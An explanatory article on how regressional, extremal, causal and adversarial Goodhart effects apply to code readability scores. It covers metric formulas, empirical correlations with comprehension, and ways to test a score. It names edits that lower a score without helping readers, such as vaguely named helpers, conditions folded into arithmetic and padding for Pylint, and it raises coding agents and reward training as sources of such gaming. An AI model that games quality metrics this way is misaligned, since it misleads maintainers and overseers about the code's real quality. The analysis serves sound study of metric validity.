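# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in code readability metrics

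## Readability scores, comprehension and the four Goodhart effects

Code readability metrics are numbers that tools compute from source code and software teams use as a proxy for how easily people can understand it. The oldest count lines or decision points. Later ones penalise nesting, combine several counts into an index, or predict how a human reader would rate the code. Teams use them to set limits on functions, block changes that break those limits, and, more recently, steer language models that write code.

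Any number of this kind can be called a readability score. It is a proxy for comprehension, which is how quickly and correctly a human reader can work out what code does. Suppose that a team's average function scored 14 on some complexity measure in spring and scores 8 in autumn, after a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs tools over many steps) has worked on the code all summer. The score has improved, and the code may be easier to understand. But the agent may instead have found changes that improve only the score, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone.

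### The scores

The running example is two small Python functions, one that adds up fees on overdue items and one that looks up a shipping price.

```python
def late_fees(orders, today):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        for item in order.items:
            if item.due < today:
                fee = item.price * 0.1
                total += fee
    return total

def shipping_cost(weight):
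    if weight > 20:
        return 30
    if weight > 10:
        return 20
    if weight > 5:
        return 10
    return 5
```

Lines of code is the simplest score, although tools differ on which lines to count. The TypeScript tool described in tsmetrics' *Maintainability Index* includes blank lines and comments, while many other counts leave them out. Both functions above have eight lines on any count. Length limits have long been criticized. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) mentioned IBM's 50-line limit and pointed out that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements can have about 33.5 million distinct paths.

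His alternative was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. McCabe drew the function as a graph, with a node for each block of straight-line code and an edge for each possible jump, and computed

v = e − n + 2p

from e edges, n nodes and p separate graphs (one, for a single function). An if-else has four edges and four nodes, so v = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For ordinary code the formula reduces to the number of decisions plus one, and a condition with an "and" in it counts as two decisions. Each example function has three decisions, so each has a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Straight-line statements never change the value. McCabe's measure was a target from the beginning: programmers had to compute it as they wrote, and to split or redo any module above 10, a limit that he described as "reasonable, but not magical".

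SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 because functions with equal cyclomatic complexity can differ greatly in difficulty. Under the rules in *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), a function starts at zero. Each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop, a conditional or a catch clause, adds one point, and most of these add a further point for every level of nesting around them. A switch statement adds one point however many cases it has. Creating a new method adds nothing. In `late_fees`, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the condition 3, for a total of 6. The three conditions in `shipping_cost` sit side by side and add 1 each, for a total of 3. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* introduces the score with a starker pair of methods, which both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 but have Cognitive Complexity scores of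 7 and 1.

Halstead volume measures size in tokens. Maurice Halstead's 1977 book, as SciTools' *Halstead* summarises it, divides a program into operators (keywords, punctuation, symbols) and operands (names and literal values). With N tokens in all and n distinct ones, the volume is

V = N × log₂(n)

If a pair of brackets counts as one token, `late_fees` has 41 tokens, 25 of them distinct, and a volume of 190. `shipping_cost` has 28 tokens, 12 of them distinct, and a volume of 100. Counting brackets or type names differently would change these figures.

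The Maintainability Index folds three of these counts into one number, and here a higher value is meant to indicate easier code:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 v − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

Some versions also include the share of comments. Visual Studio, according to Microsoft's *Code metrics*, multiplies the result by 100/171, replaces negative values with zero, and colours everything from 20 upwards green. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, traces the constants to the early 1990s, when Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister took engineers' ratings of a few small Hewlett-Packard systems in C and Pascal, computed 40 metrics on the same systems, and used regression to find the combination that fitted the ratings best. Tool vendors kept the constants without recalibrating them, but changed the thresholds. The original thresholds were 85 and 65, whereas Visual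 Studio's green begins at about 34 on the original scale, so a function can score below both old thresholds and still show up green. Microsoft set its thresholds low because it wanted red to indicate a problem with high confidence.

The index also measures little more than line count. The Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025) took 730,000 methods from 47 Java projects, replaced volume and cyclomatic complexity with estimates from lines of code alone, and came within 5% of the real index for 98.6% of the methods. This formula gives 108.5 for every eight-line function, while the true values for the two examples are 109.1 and 112.4.

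| Score | `late_fees` | `shipping_cost` |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 | 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 6 | 3 |
| Halstead volume | 190 | 100 |
| Maintainability Index, original scale | 109.1 | 112.4 |
| Maintainability Index, Visual Studio scale | 64 | 66 |

Linter scores work differently. A linter is a program that reports breaches of style and quality rules, and Pylint, a linter for Python, turns its reports into a mark out of ten:

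score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring messages + convention messages) / statements

Pylint's default formula gives a module with 40 statements, one error, two warnings and three convention messages a score of 10 − 10 × 10/40 = 7.5. Older versions could produce negative scores, but the default formula has had a minimum of zero since version 2.13.

The last kind is the learned readability model. Researchers ask readers to rate snippets, compute features of each snippet, and fit a model that predicts the rating from the features. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reuses one such collection, which holds 100 Java snippets and the ratings of 121 students. A toy model with two features might be 4.5 − 0.03 × (average line length) − 0.4 × (deepest nesting), which gives 2.8 to a snippet with 30-character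 lines and two levels of nesting. Real models use more features. The Maintainability Index also belongs to this family by origin, because its formula was fitted to the ratings of a handful of engineers.

### How experiments measure comprehension

Comprehension cannot be measured directly, so experimenters give people a piece of code and a task, such as working out its output, answering questions about it, filling in missing parts or finding a bug, and record how they do. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten such studies, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. Nine of the studies recorded time, six correctness, four asked for ratings of how understandable the code seemed, and one used a brain scanner to estimate concentration.

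Nobody knows how well these measures agree with one another, and there are good reasons to expect that they don't. A reader can slow down on a hard function until they get the right answer, so the difficulty shows up in reading time but not in correctness. The pooled data are consistent with this, since Cognitive Complexity correlated much more strongly with reading time than with correct answers. Ratings record how hard the code felt, which may depend on other factors.

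Combining the measures does not solve the problem. Muñoz Barón and colleagues computed a composite, (time / longest time) × (1 − correctness / best correctness), in which a higher value means harder code. Suppose that readers need 40 seconds for snippet A and answer 80% of the questions correctly, and need 120 seconds for snippet B and answer them all correctly. If B has the longest time and the best correctness, A scores 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.07 and B scores 0, so the composite ranks B as easier although it took three times as long.

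Most of these experiments also use short snippets from code the readers don't know, so they have to work out the meaning line by line. A maintainer who knows the codebase often starts from an expectation of what the code does. A score that predicts the first kind of reading may predict the second less well. A claim that a score tracks comprehension is therefore incomplete without saying how comprehension was measured and who the readers were.

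### Goodhart's law and its four effects

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For code, the regularity is that functions with better readability scores tend to be easier to understand. The pressure may be a limit on the score, a merge gate, or a reward that a model is trained to increase.

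Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, modeled them more formally. Let M be the readability score (the proxy) and G be comprehension (the goal), both signed so that higher is better.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. The model is M = G + noise, where M is the score and G is comprehension. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a program that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in comprehension. A developer who asks a language model for twenty versions of `late_fees` and keeps the one with the lowest Cognitive Complexity will probably get a version clearer than most. But that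 version is also more likely than most to have difficulties that Cognitive Complexity doesn't count, such as misleading names or a dense arithmetic expression. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid. If it is the only effect present, the option with the best score still has the highest expected comprehension, but the score overstates the expected improvement.

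In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy M directly and the goal G stays the same, because the two were linked only through something else. In the simplest model, a third factor X drives both M and G, and the change affects M without going through X. In ordinary code, X might be the programmer's understanding of the problem, which produces sensible functions and, as a by-product, low scores. Moving the inner loop of `late_fees` into a helper function lowers the highest Cognitive Complexity from 6 to 3, because the nesting count restarts inside the helper. Cyclomatic complexity drops from 4 to 3 in the worst function and rises from 4 to 5 in total. These scores are the same whether the helper is named `order_fees` or `helper2`. Campbell adds no points for a method because a call with an evocative name can replace several statements for the reader, but the counting rules don't depend on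 the name.

Extremal Goodhart can occur when extreme values of the proxy lie in a region where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the goal G equals M + x while the proxy M is below some threshold a, and M + y above it, which is a problem when y is much lower than x. The Maintainability Index has such a region. For example, a 60-line TypeScript function with a Halstead volume of 2,000 and a cyclomatic complexity of 8 has an index of 37 on the Visual Studio scale. The same function written on a single line has an index of 76 in any tool that counts the lines a function spans, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the length term vanishes. People do not write functions that way, so a study of ordinary code would not reveal the problem, but a search through enough candidates guided only by the index could still produce such a function.

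In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal makes its own results score well on the proxy. The team's score is M = G + X, where X is whatever raises the score without helping a reader. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's own metric as its goal multiplied by X, so when the team picks programs with a high M, it also tends to pick the ones that serve the agent. The agent may have had its goal all along or acquired it from an incentive that the team created. For example, a contractor's payment may depend on getting the module from the Pylint example, which scores 7.5, past a gate of 8.0. Adding forty trivial statements that trigger no messages doubles the denominator and raises the score to 8.75, but all the original faults remain. A contractor could do this without malice, simply by caring more about passing the gate than about the next reader.

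### Choosing programs and editing them

All of this depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly people or programs select or change code to raise a score. In the simplest case, it is the number of candidates, so a team that keeps the best of a hundred versions applies more pressure than one that keeps the better of two. More rounds of rewriting or more training steps also increase the pressure.

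Garrabrant has a geometrical example of what more selection pressure can do. Suppose programs are points in a plane, with score on one axis and comprehension on the other. The points form a correlated cloud, and no possible program lies outside a large circle around the average. If we draw some points and keep the one with the highest score, drawing more points at first improves both its score and its comprehension. With enough draws, though, the winner is near the point on the circle where the score is greatest, and comprehension there is only average, because the boundary now determines the outcome instead of the correlation.

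People can optimize a readability score by choosing among finished programs or by editing a program. Choosing a program does not change how easy it is to read, but editing it to change its score is an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the causal effect to intervention, and in Garrabrant's original post the effect disappears when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of bringing them about. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten finished functions can therefore choose badly because the scores are noisy, because they fall in an extreme range or because a supplier rigged the candidates, but the picking itself cannot produce the causal effect.

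The border between choosing programs and editing them is easy to cross without noticing. Choosing among ten samples from a code-writing model is no longer pure choice if the prompt told the model to keep every function below a complexity of 10. The score then influenced how the code was written, so each sample is effectively an edited program. A useful check is to ask whether the program would have come out the same if nobody had intended to compute the score.

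Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, built a loop that is plainly on the editing side. A model wrote a program, and if the program failed its tests, they identified the five metrics, out of 53, that mattered most for predicting failure and told the model to rewrite it with different values for those five. The loop ran for up to five rounds. Its purpose was correctness, and on a standard set of Python problems it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of first-try solutions by 35.71%, against 12.5% for a loop that used test results without the metrics. The result is no evidence about comprehension, but a team that wanted to raise a readability score would build much the same loop, with the score in place of the five metrics.

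Training on a reward is harder to classify as choice or editing. Each step only favours some finished samples over others, but over many steps this changes how the model writes, and habits that raise the score without helping readers can spread. It seems safer to treat it as editing. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal effect, reasoning that most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem. A coding agent that rewrites functions to satisfy a linter does act in such an environment.

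### The order of the tests

The four effects have different causes, so they call for different evidence, and some of that evidence is useless without the rest. It makes sense to study the regressional effect first, by measuring how well the score predicts comprehension in code that nobody has optimized for it. This requires only existing snippets and a group of readers. If the score predicts comprehension poorly even there, the other effects have little predictive value to reduce.

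The next step is to test for the causal effect, which takes an experiment that changes the score without changing the code's behaviour. If a coding agent made the edits, its individual changes can show whether the score fell because of a real simplification or a string of helpers named `helper2`. Once a relation between score and comprehension is established, the next question is over what range of scores it holds. That question is worth settling before a training run starts, since training may push the score well past the range in which people tested it.

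The check for rigged scores comes last because an adversary works through the other three effects. As Manheim and Garrabrant describe it, the agent makes regressional error worse, creates an extremal effect or intervenes causally. A judge who already knows how noisy the score is, which edits raise it without making the code easier to understand, and where it stops tracking comprehension therefore also knows where to look for rigging. After that, it makes sense to ask which of the four effects dominates as pressure on the score rises. This order is a default. When the code comes from a supplier whose payment depends on the score, it is probably better to check for rigging first.

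## Measuring how well a score predicts comprehension before it is optimized

The size of the regressional effect depends mainly on the correlation between a readability score and comprehension in code that nobody wrote or edited to improve the score. The effect disappears at a correlation of 1, and at 0 a team that keeps the best-scoring version of a function might as well choose at random. Published estimates for the common scores range from about zero to above 0.5, and much of that spread seems to come from how researchers set up their experiments.

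### Running the test

The snippets should be ordinary code written by people, preferably from the codebase where the team will use the score, and their scores should vary enough for a relation to show. For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues collected methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten Java systems. They then used an algorithm that repeatedly added the method most different from those already chosen, until they had five from each system.

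Fifty snippets is about the smallest sample a team can work with. A correlation of 0.3 over 50 snippets has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.53, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good. With 200 snippets, the interval narrows to about 0.17 to 0.42. The ten data sets that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ranged from six to 126 snippets.

Readers should resemble the people who will maintain the code, and they should not see the scores. Each snippet needs several readers, because reading time depends on the person as well as the code. Scalabrino and colleagues gave each of their 63 students and developers up to eight methods, chosen at random but balanced so that every method had about nine readers.

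The task should make readers prove that they understood. In the same experiment, participants read a method, with access to the surrounding code and the web, and then clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". The software recorded how long they took to click. The method was then hidden from those who said they understood it, and they answered three questions, such as what an abbreviation in a name stood for or why the method called another one. The questions matter because code can look clear and still mislead. In the paper's example, four short lines fetch a cookie from a library and add it to a web request. The names are good and every readability model would rate the code as readable, but a reader who doesn't know the library cannot tell whether the call might return nothing or throw an exception.

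The calculation averages time and correctness over each snippet's readers, then correlates each average with the score. Reports use different correlation coefficients, whose values are not directly comparable. For normally distributed data, a Kendall rank correlation of 0.19 corresponds to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of about 0.3, so a reader who compares the two numbers directly will wrongly conclude that one score predicts much worse than the other.

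The last step is a control for length. Long functions tend to have more branches and also take longer to read, so a complexity score may correlate with reading time only because both follow length. The partial correlation removes the part that length explains:

r(score, time | length) = (r_st − r_sl × r_tl) / √((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_tl²))

Here r_st is the correlation of score and time, r_sl that of score and length, and r_tl that of time and length. Suppose that a complexity score correlates 0.54 with reading time and 0.7 with line count, and that line count correlates 0.6 with reading time. The partial correlation is then (0.54 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.21. A team that only wants predictions can still use the score, but line count alone would predict reading time slightly better, and the score adds little to it. An experiment with edited code could test whether length is also a common cause,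 so that editing code to change its score doesn't change its reading time.

### The older scores

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics in this way: 105 computed from the code, 11 from its documentation, and 5 from the readers' experience and the popularity of the libraries involved. These included line counts, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and several published readability models, but not Cognitive Complexity. From 444 evaluations they derived six measures of understanding, including one for deceptive methods, which readers wrongly believed they had understood. They concluded that none of the 121 metrics captured understandability. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one metric correlated even weakly with time (0.11), and the strongest correlation with readers' own judgement was −0.13. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better, but not well enough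 for practical use. Asher Trockman and colleagues had earlier reanalysed a smaller version of the same data and concluded more hopefully that combinations of metrics have some power to separate understood from misunderstood code.

A year later, the pooled analysis of Cognitive Complexity gave a better result for at least one score. Muñoz Barón and colleagues calculated the correlation within each data set, then combined the results with a method that allows the true correlation to differ between studies.

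| Measure of comprehension | Studies | Snippets | Pooled correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity (three regions) | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

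A valid complexity score should correlate positively with time and with the combined measure, and negatively with correctness and ratings. All four pooled values have the right sign. The range in the last column is more worrying for a team that wants to reuse a pooled value, because in at least one study people answered more questions correctly on the more complex snippets. The pooled value averages very different experiments, and the correlation in a new codebase could fall anywhere in the range.

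The figure of 0.54 for time also does not control for length. None of the original experiments was designed to evaluate Cognitive Complexity, so their snippets don't separate complexity from size. Almost all the snippets were also simple. Only two of the ten data sets contained any snippet scoring above 15, the default threshold at which SonarQube, SonarSource's code checker, reports a function as too complex.

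Scalabrino and colleagues found no correlation above 0.13 among 121 metrics, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues found 0.54 for a similar metric. Part of the difference is probably statistical. Scalabrino and colleagues tested how well a metric predicts an individual developer's understanding of a snippet, whereas Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged over all readers of each snippet, which removes much of the variation between readers. Suppose that differences between snippets account for only 10% of the variance in individual reading times, and that a score correlates 0.5 with a snippet's true average difficulty. The same score will then correlate 0.5 × √0.1 = 0.16 with individual times and 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 with averages over nine readers.

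There is some evidence that readers differ this much. In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment in which three Master's students with similar skills had fixed bugs in 28 Java methods. The original models predicted repair time from code metrics with a typical error of 27% to 32%. When seven Bachelor's students with more varied backgrounds worked on the same methods, no metric correlated with their times, and the two best models had errors of 42% and 48%, even though they covered only successful repairs. On eight methods, at least one student failed and another succeeded. When several students solved the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. The researchers also plotted the data from the study of 121 metrics and found the same wide differences between readers. They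 concluded that skill matters much more than code. Seven students who timed themselves are weak evidence for such a general claim, and even if skill has a large effect, code could still have a real effect that shows up once enough people have read each snippet.

*Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (Esposito, Janes and colleagues, 2023) shows how much averaging can matter. In the study, 216 developers with one to four years of experience rated twelve Java classes from Apache projects on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), without seeing the complexity scores. Over the individual ratings, the rank correlation was −0.38 for cyclomatic complexity and −0.33 for Cognitive Complexity. Averaging the ratings of each class first gives correlations of about −0.8 and −0.7, calculated from the published counts. These stronger correlations are usually more relevant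 to a team, which wants to know how hard the code will be for its readers on average. But they rest on only twelve classes, with cyclomatic complexities from 2 to 130, and a sample with such extreme contrasts tends to produce a stronger correlation than everyday code would.

One of those classes shows that size alone can make code harder to understand. It had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 but a Cognitive Complexity of 0, because it consisted largely of methods without branches, each of which adds one point to the first score and none to the second. Its Cognitive Complexity score therefore placed it with the easiest classes in the set, but its average rating was 3.2, well below the 3.9 and 4.0 of the two other classes that scored 0.

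Esposito and colleagues also found that developers mostly agreed that classes with low complexity were easy, but their opinions on complex classes varied widely. About three quarters of them rated a class with a cyclomatic complexity of 7 as easy or very easy. For the class with 130, just over half chose one of the two difficult ratings, and about a sixth found it easy. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a low score is more informative than a high one, and a single correlation does not show this difference. The study recorded only opinions, so we cannot tell from it whether the developers who found a complex class easy had understood it.

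### Learned scores

Researchers have recently tried to improve on these correlations with language models. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) draw on earlier literature to sharply criticize the older scores. They write that Halstead's measures rest on disputed assumptions, and that some of the relationships that seem to support them follow from how Halstead defined the terms. They also write that cyclomatic complexity overlaps so strongly with lines of code that the line count often predicts as well or better, and that Cognitive Complexity adds up arbitrary penalties and ignores names and layout.

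Their own model is a linear regression on eleven features. Four are traditional, such as operators per line and the length of the longest line. Two use embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, to estimate whether the names and operations in a snippet belong together. The other five measure surprisal, the number of bits that a language model needs to predict a piece of code from what comes before it:

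surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A name to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10. In one example, Wang and Barr changed only a variable's name. A fitting name had the lowest surprisal, and vague or misleading ones had higher surprisal. None of the structural counts distinguishes `order_fees` from `helper2`, so surprisal adds information about names, which readers rely on.

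They compared the model's scores with human ratings on 1,100 samples from six data sets. When they trained on five sets and tested on the sixth, the average rank correlation was 0.64. The best earlier model, which uses only lines of code, Halstead volume and token entropy, reached 0.53. A plain count of statements averaged −0.36, so length alone accounts for much of what these models predict. In the pooled studies of Cognitive Complexity, the correlation with ratings was −0.29, no better than the statement count, although the snippets were largely different.

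The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The new model reached 0.87 on one of the six sets, a development set of 17 programs that the researchers rated themselves. That set counts as much in the average as a set of 360. Without it, the average is 0.59, against 0.53 for the best older model. Wang and Barr also note that they chose the eleven features using all six data sets, so the held-out set was never entirely new. Their target was always a rating, and no reader in these data had to answer a question about the code or find a bug in it.

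One can also ask a language model for a score directly. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had an average correlation of 0.54, but the correlation ranged from 0.21 on one set to 0.76 on another. Its review of one snippet criticized a one-letter name, unexplained Boolean arguments and a long last line, then gave the snippet 18 points out of 20. The 121 people who had rated that snippet placed it in the bottom sixth of its set.

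Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, found similar problems with preferences between two solutions to the same task. They collected judgements from 73 experts on about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets and tested 13 models. Many models changed their choice when the two snippets swapped places. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' overall distribution of preferences but still disagreed with them considerably on individual pairs. A language model's ratings of code therefore need the same test against readers as any other readability score before anyone uses them to select code.

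### What selection does with an imperfect score

A correlation can now be turned into a prediction about selection. Take the score M and comprehension G again, now both measured in standard deviations from the average. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, comprehension has two parts:

G = r × M + √(1 − r²) × Z

Z is the part of comprehension that the score M misses, and it is independent of M. If a team generates n versions of a function and keeps the one with the highest M, Z still averages zero in the version it keeps. The expected comprehension of that version is therefore r times its expected score.

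The highest score among ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of 1.54. This rises to 2.51 for a hundred draws and 3.24 for a thousand. The table uses a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the pooled correlation for ratings and between those for correctness and time.

| Versions tried | Expected score gain | Expected comprehension gain | Gap | Chance that the winner is harder to understand than an average version |
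|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 32% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 16% |

All gains are in standard deviations. Under these conditions, more selection raises comprehension from 0.46 to 0.97 and halves the risk of picking a version that is worse than average. But the score increasingly overstates the improvement. A reported improvement of 3.24 is 2.27 too high, even though nobody has gamed the score.

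The gains also come slowly. Going from 100 to 1,000 versions adds 0.22 standard deviations of comprehension. Someone who could judge comprehension without error would expect a gain of 0.85 from choosing among three versions, more than the score achieves with 100. Real readers make errors, but the comparison suggests that an hour of a colleague's attention may help more than another batch of samples.

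The result depends strongly on the correlation. If it is 0.13, the size of the pooled figure for correctness, choosing the best-scoring of a hundred versions improves comprehension by only 0.33 standard deviations. If it is 0.54, the size of the figure for time, the improvement is 1.35. The practical reason to run the test is that a team needs to know which correlation applies to its code to judge whether selection is worth the effort.

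### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that the relation between score and comprehension is linear, with the same scatter at every score. The ratings of the twelve Apache classes suggest that the scatter is not constant, since opinions varied more about complex code than about simple code. The calculation also assumes normally distributed errors. If the score occasionally makes very large errors, a search through many versions will tend to find them, and further selection may then stop improving comprehension.

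The versions must also be independent. Samples that a language model writes from one prompt are often similar, so a hundred of them may offer no more choice than twenty independent ones. This reduces the gains in both the score and comprehension.

A less obvious assumption is that the correlation from the test also holds among the candidates. Experimenters usually compare different functions, often chosen to be as different as possible. A team that picks the best of ten candidates compares ten versions of the same function, whose scores will differ less. If the scores vary only half as much as in the experiment and the variation in comprehension that the score doesn't explain stays the same, a correlation of 0.3 drops to about 0.16. The most useful test therefore includes several versions of each function and shows each reader only one of them. If a language model wrote the candidates, a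 correlation measured on human-written code may not apply to them at all.

Finally, the arithmetic covers only a choice between versions that nobody has edited or rigged to raise the score.

### Discounting the score and finding a better one

The team can discount the score by calculating the expected value of the goal for the observed value of the proxy, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends. With reading time as the measure of comprehension, the formula is

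expected time = average time + r × (SD of time / SD of score) × (score − average score)

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose that the versions of a function have an average Cognitive Complexity of 12 with a standard deviation of 4, that readers take 90 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 30, and that score and time correlate at 0.3. Each point of complexity then corresponds to 0.3 × 30/4 = 2.25 seconds. The best of ten versions will have a complexity of about 6, and its expected reading time is about 76 seconds. Someone who assumed that time improves as much as the score, standard deviation for standard deviation, would predict 44 seconds.

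A regression of time on score gives a better estimate of the slope, here 2.25 seconds per point, than a calculation from published correlations. Differences between readers weaken a correlation, as the contrast between individual and averaged ratings showed, but on average they don't change the slope. The slope also changes less than the correlation when the candidates vary less than the snippets in the experiment did.

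A second measure can check the discount if its error is independent of the first score's error. The team can then select a version with one measure and estimate the true gain with the other. Cyclomatic complexity is a poor check on Cognitive Complexity because both count branches and ignore names, so a version that scores too well on one will usually score too well on the other. Timing a few readers on the selected version is a much better check.

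Combining scores also helps more when their errors are independent. Two scores that each correlate 0.3 with comprehension reach about 0.41 together if their errors are unrelated, but only 0.32 if the scores correlate 0.8 with each other. This may be one reason why models that combined many of the 121 metrics, a large share of which are variations on the same counts, improved so little on single metrics.

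The more effective remedy is a score that correlates more strongly with comprehension. At a correlation of 0.63, picking the best of ten versions gives an expected comprehension gain of 0.97, the same as picking the best of a thousand at a correlation of 0.3. Wang and Barr's model has a correlation of about 0.63 with ratings, but nobody has reported its correlation with reading time or correct answers. A team considering a switch to a learned score should therefore test the old and new scores on the same snippets, with the same readers and questions, and compare each with a simple line count.

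## Testing whether changing the score changes comprehension

Suppose that functions with lower Cognitive Complexity take less time to read, including in a team's own codebase, when nobody has optimized the code for the score. A developer then rewrites one function to lower its Cognitive Complexity by eight points. We can't tell from the correlation whether the new version is faster to read, because the correlation was measured on functions that nobody had rewritten to lower their scores. Researchers can settle the question by editing code and timing readers on both versions.

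### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant separate three causal cases according to what somebody changes. Readers benefit in only one of them.

In a shared-cause intervention, some factor X drives both the score and comprehension, and someone changes X. The amount of code is a plausible X, since more code usually means more decisions to count and more text to read. Suppose that `shipping_cost` had started with a redundant test:

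```python
def shipping_cost(weight):
    if weight > 25:
        return 30
    if weight > 20:
        return 30
    ...
```

Deleting the first test lowers the cyclomatic complexity from 5 to 4 and leaves less to read. The edit is worth making, but many such edits make the score less useful, because once X is held constant, only the error terms still connect the score to the goal. If a team trims every function to about the same length, the correlation between score and reading time falls to the partial correlation, which in the earlier example was 0.21 instead of 0.54. The functions are easier to read than before, but the score is now little help in choosing which of them to improve next.

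An intermediary intervention acts on a chain that runs from the goal to the score. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, examined 604,000 methods from 49 large open-source projects and found that methods with several comments were longer and more complex than methods with none. In Python, they averaged 34 lines against 12. Chin and Holmes suggest that developers add comments where code needs explaining, so the presence of comments can serve as a sign of difficulty. Now suppose that a team counts comments, treats a low count as good, and tells its developers that clear code needs no explanation. The first of these lines disappears:

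```python
    # The carrier charges the lower rate at exactly 10 kg, so keep ">".
    if weight > 10:
        return 20
```

Deleting the comment improves the score, but the score no longer tracks difficulty, because a rule, rather than the author's judgement, now determines whether a comment exists. In the general model, this kind of intervention need not affect comprehension, but here it probably does some harm because the comment was useful. Versions of the Maintainability Index that reward comments have the opposite problem, because developers can add comments just as easily.

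Metric manipulation sets the score directly and leaves everything else alone. The condition in `late_fees` can move into the arithmetic:

```python
def late_fees(orders, today):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        for item in order.items:
            total += item.price * 0.1 * (item.due < today)
    return total
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the totals stay the same. Cognitive Complexity drops from 6 to 3 and cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 3. A reader still has to notice that only overdue items count, but that condition is now at the end of a multiplication.

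These cases can arise even when everyone understands how code works because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the intervention itself changes the relationship between the score and comprehension. Mistaken beliefs about causes lead to a different problem when people only choose among finished versions. If length drives both the score and reading time, and the candidates are about equally long, the score is a poor guide to which one to keep.

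### Code length as a shared cause

The classic work on length as a confounder (a third factor that makes two others move together) concerns faults. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recounts that El Emam and colleagues studied the CK metrics, a standard set of measures for object-oriented classes, and found that most were no longer associated with faults after controlling for class size. They called a metric that fails this check "effectively a proxy for size". Partial correlation controlling for size has since become the standard way to validate a new metric. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the line count first, because a few pieces of code are far longer than the rest.

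*Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics* (2020) also found that the longest code matters most, with most of the strong correlations between metrics occurring in the longest quarter of classes. Cyclomatic complexity can overlap almost completely with length. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in a mature library, with an adjusted R² of 0.925. The fitted line was forced through zero, and statistical software usually calculates R² differently in that case, which makes the fit look tighter.

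*How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) objects to controlling for size. In real programs, more coupling between classes usually takes more lines, so it makes little sense to ask what happens when coupling rises and the line count stays constant. More decisions usually take more lines too. Length may therefore cause both complexity and slow reading, or complexity may slow readers down by adding lines. A partial correlation removes the effect of length in either case, but removing it would be wrong in the second case.

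The two accounts predict different results when someone edits the code. With the correlations from the partial-correlation example (0.54 between complexity and reading time, 0.7 between complexity and length, 0.6 between length and reading time), a regression of reading time on both complexity and length gives these coefficients, in standard deviations:

complexity: (0.54 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.24

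length: (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.54) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.44

Suppose an edit lowers complexity by one standard deviation. Based on the plain correlation, reading time would fall by 0.54 standard deviations. If length is a shared cause of complexity and reading time, and the edit leaves length unchanged, the expected reduction is 0.24. If the edit also adds half a standard deviation of code, as splitting a function into several might, the expected reduction is 0.24 − 0.22 = 0.02, or practically nothing. If length is instead a consequence of complexity, removing decisions will usually remove lines as well, so the full 0.54 is a fair estimate for edits that remove decisions, but not for edits that only move them elsewhere.

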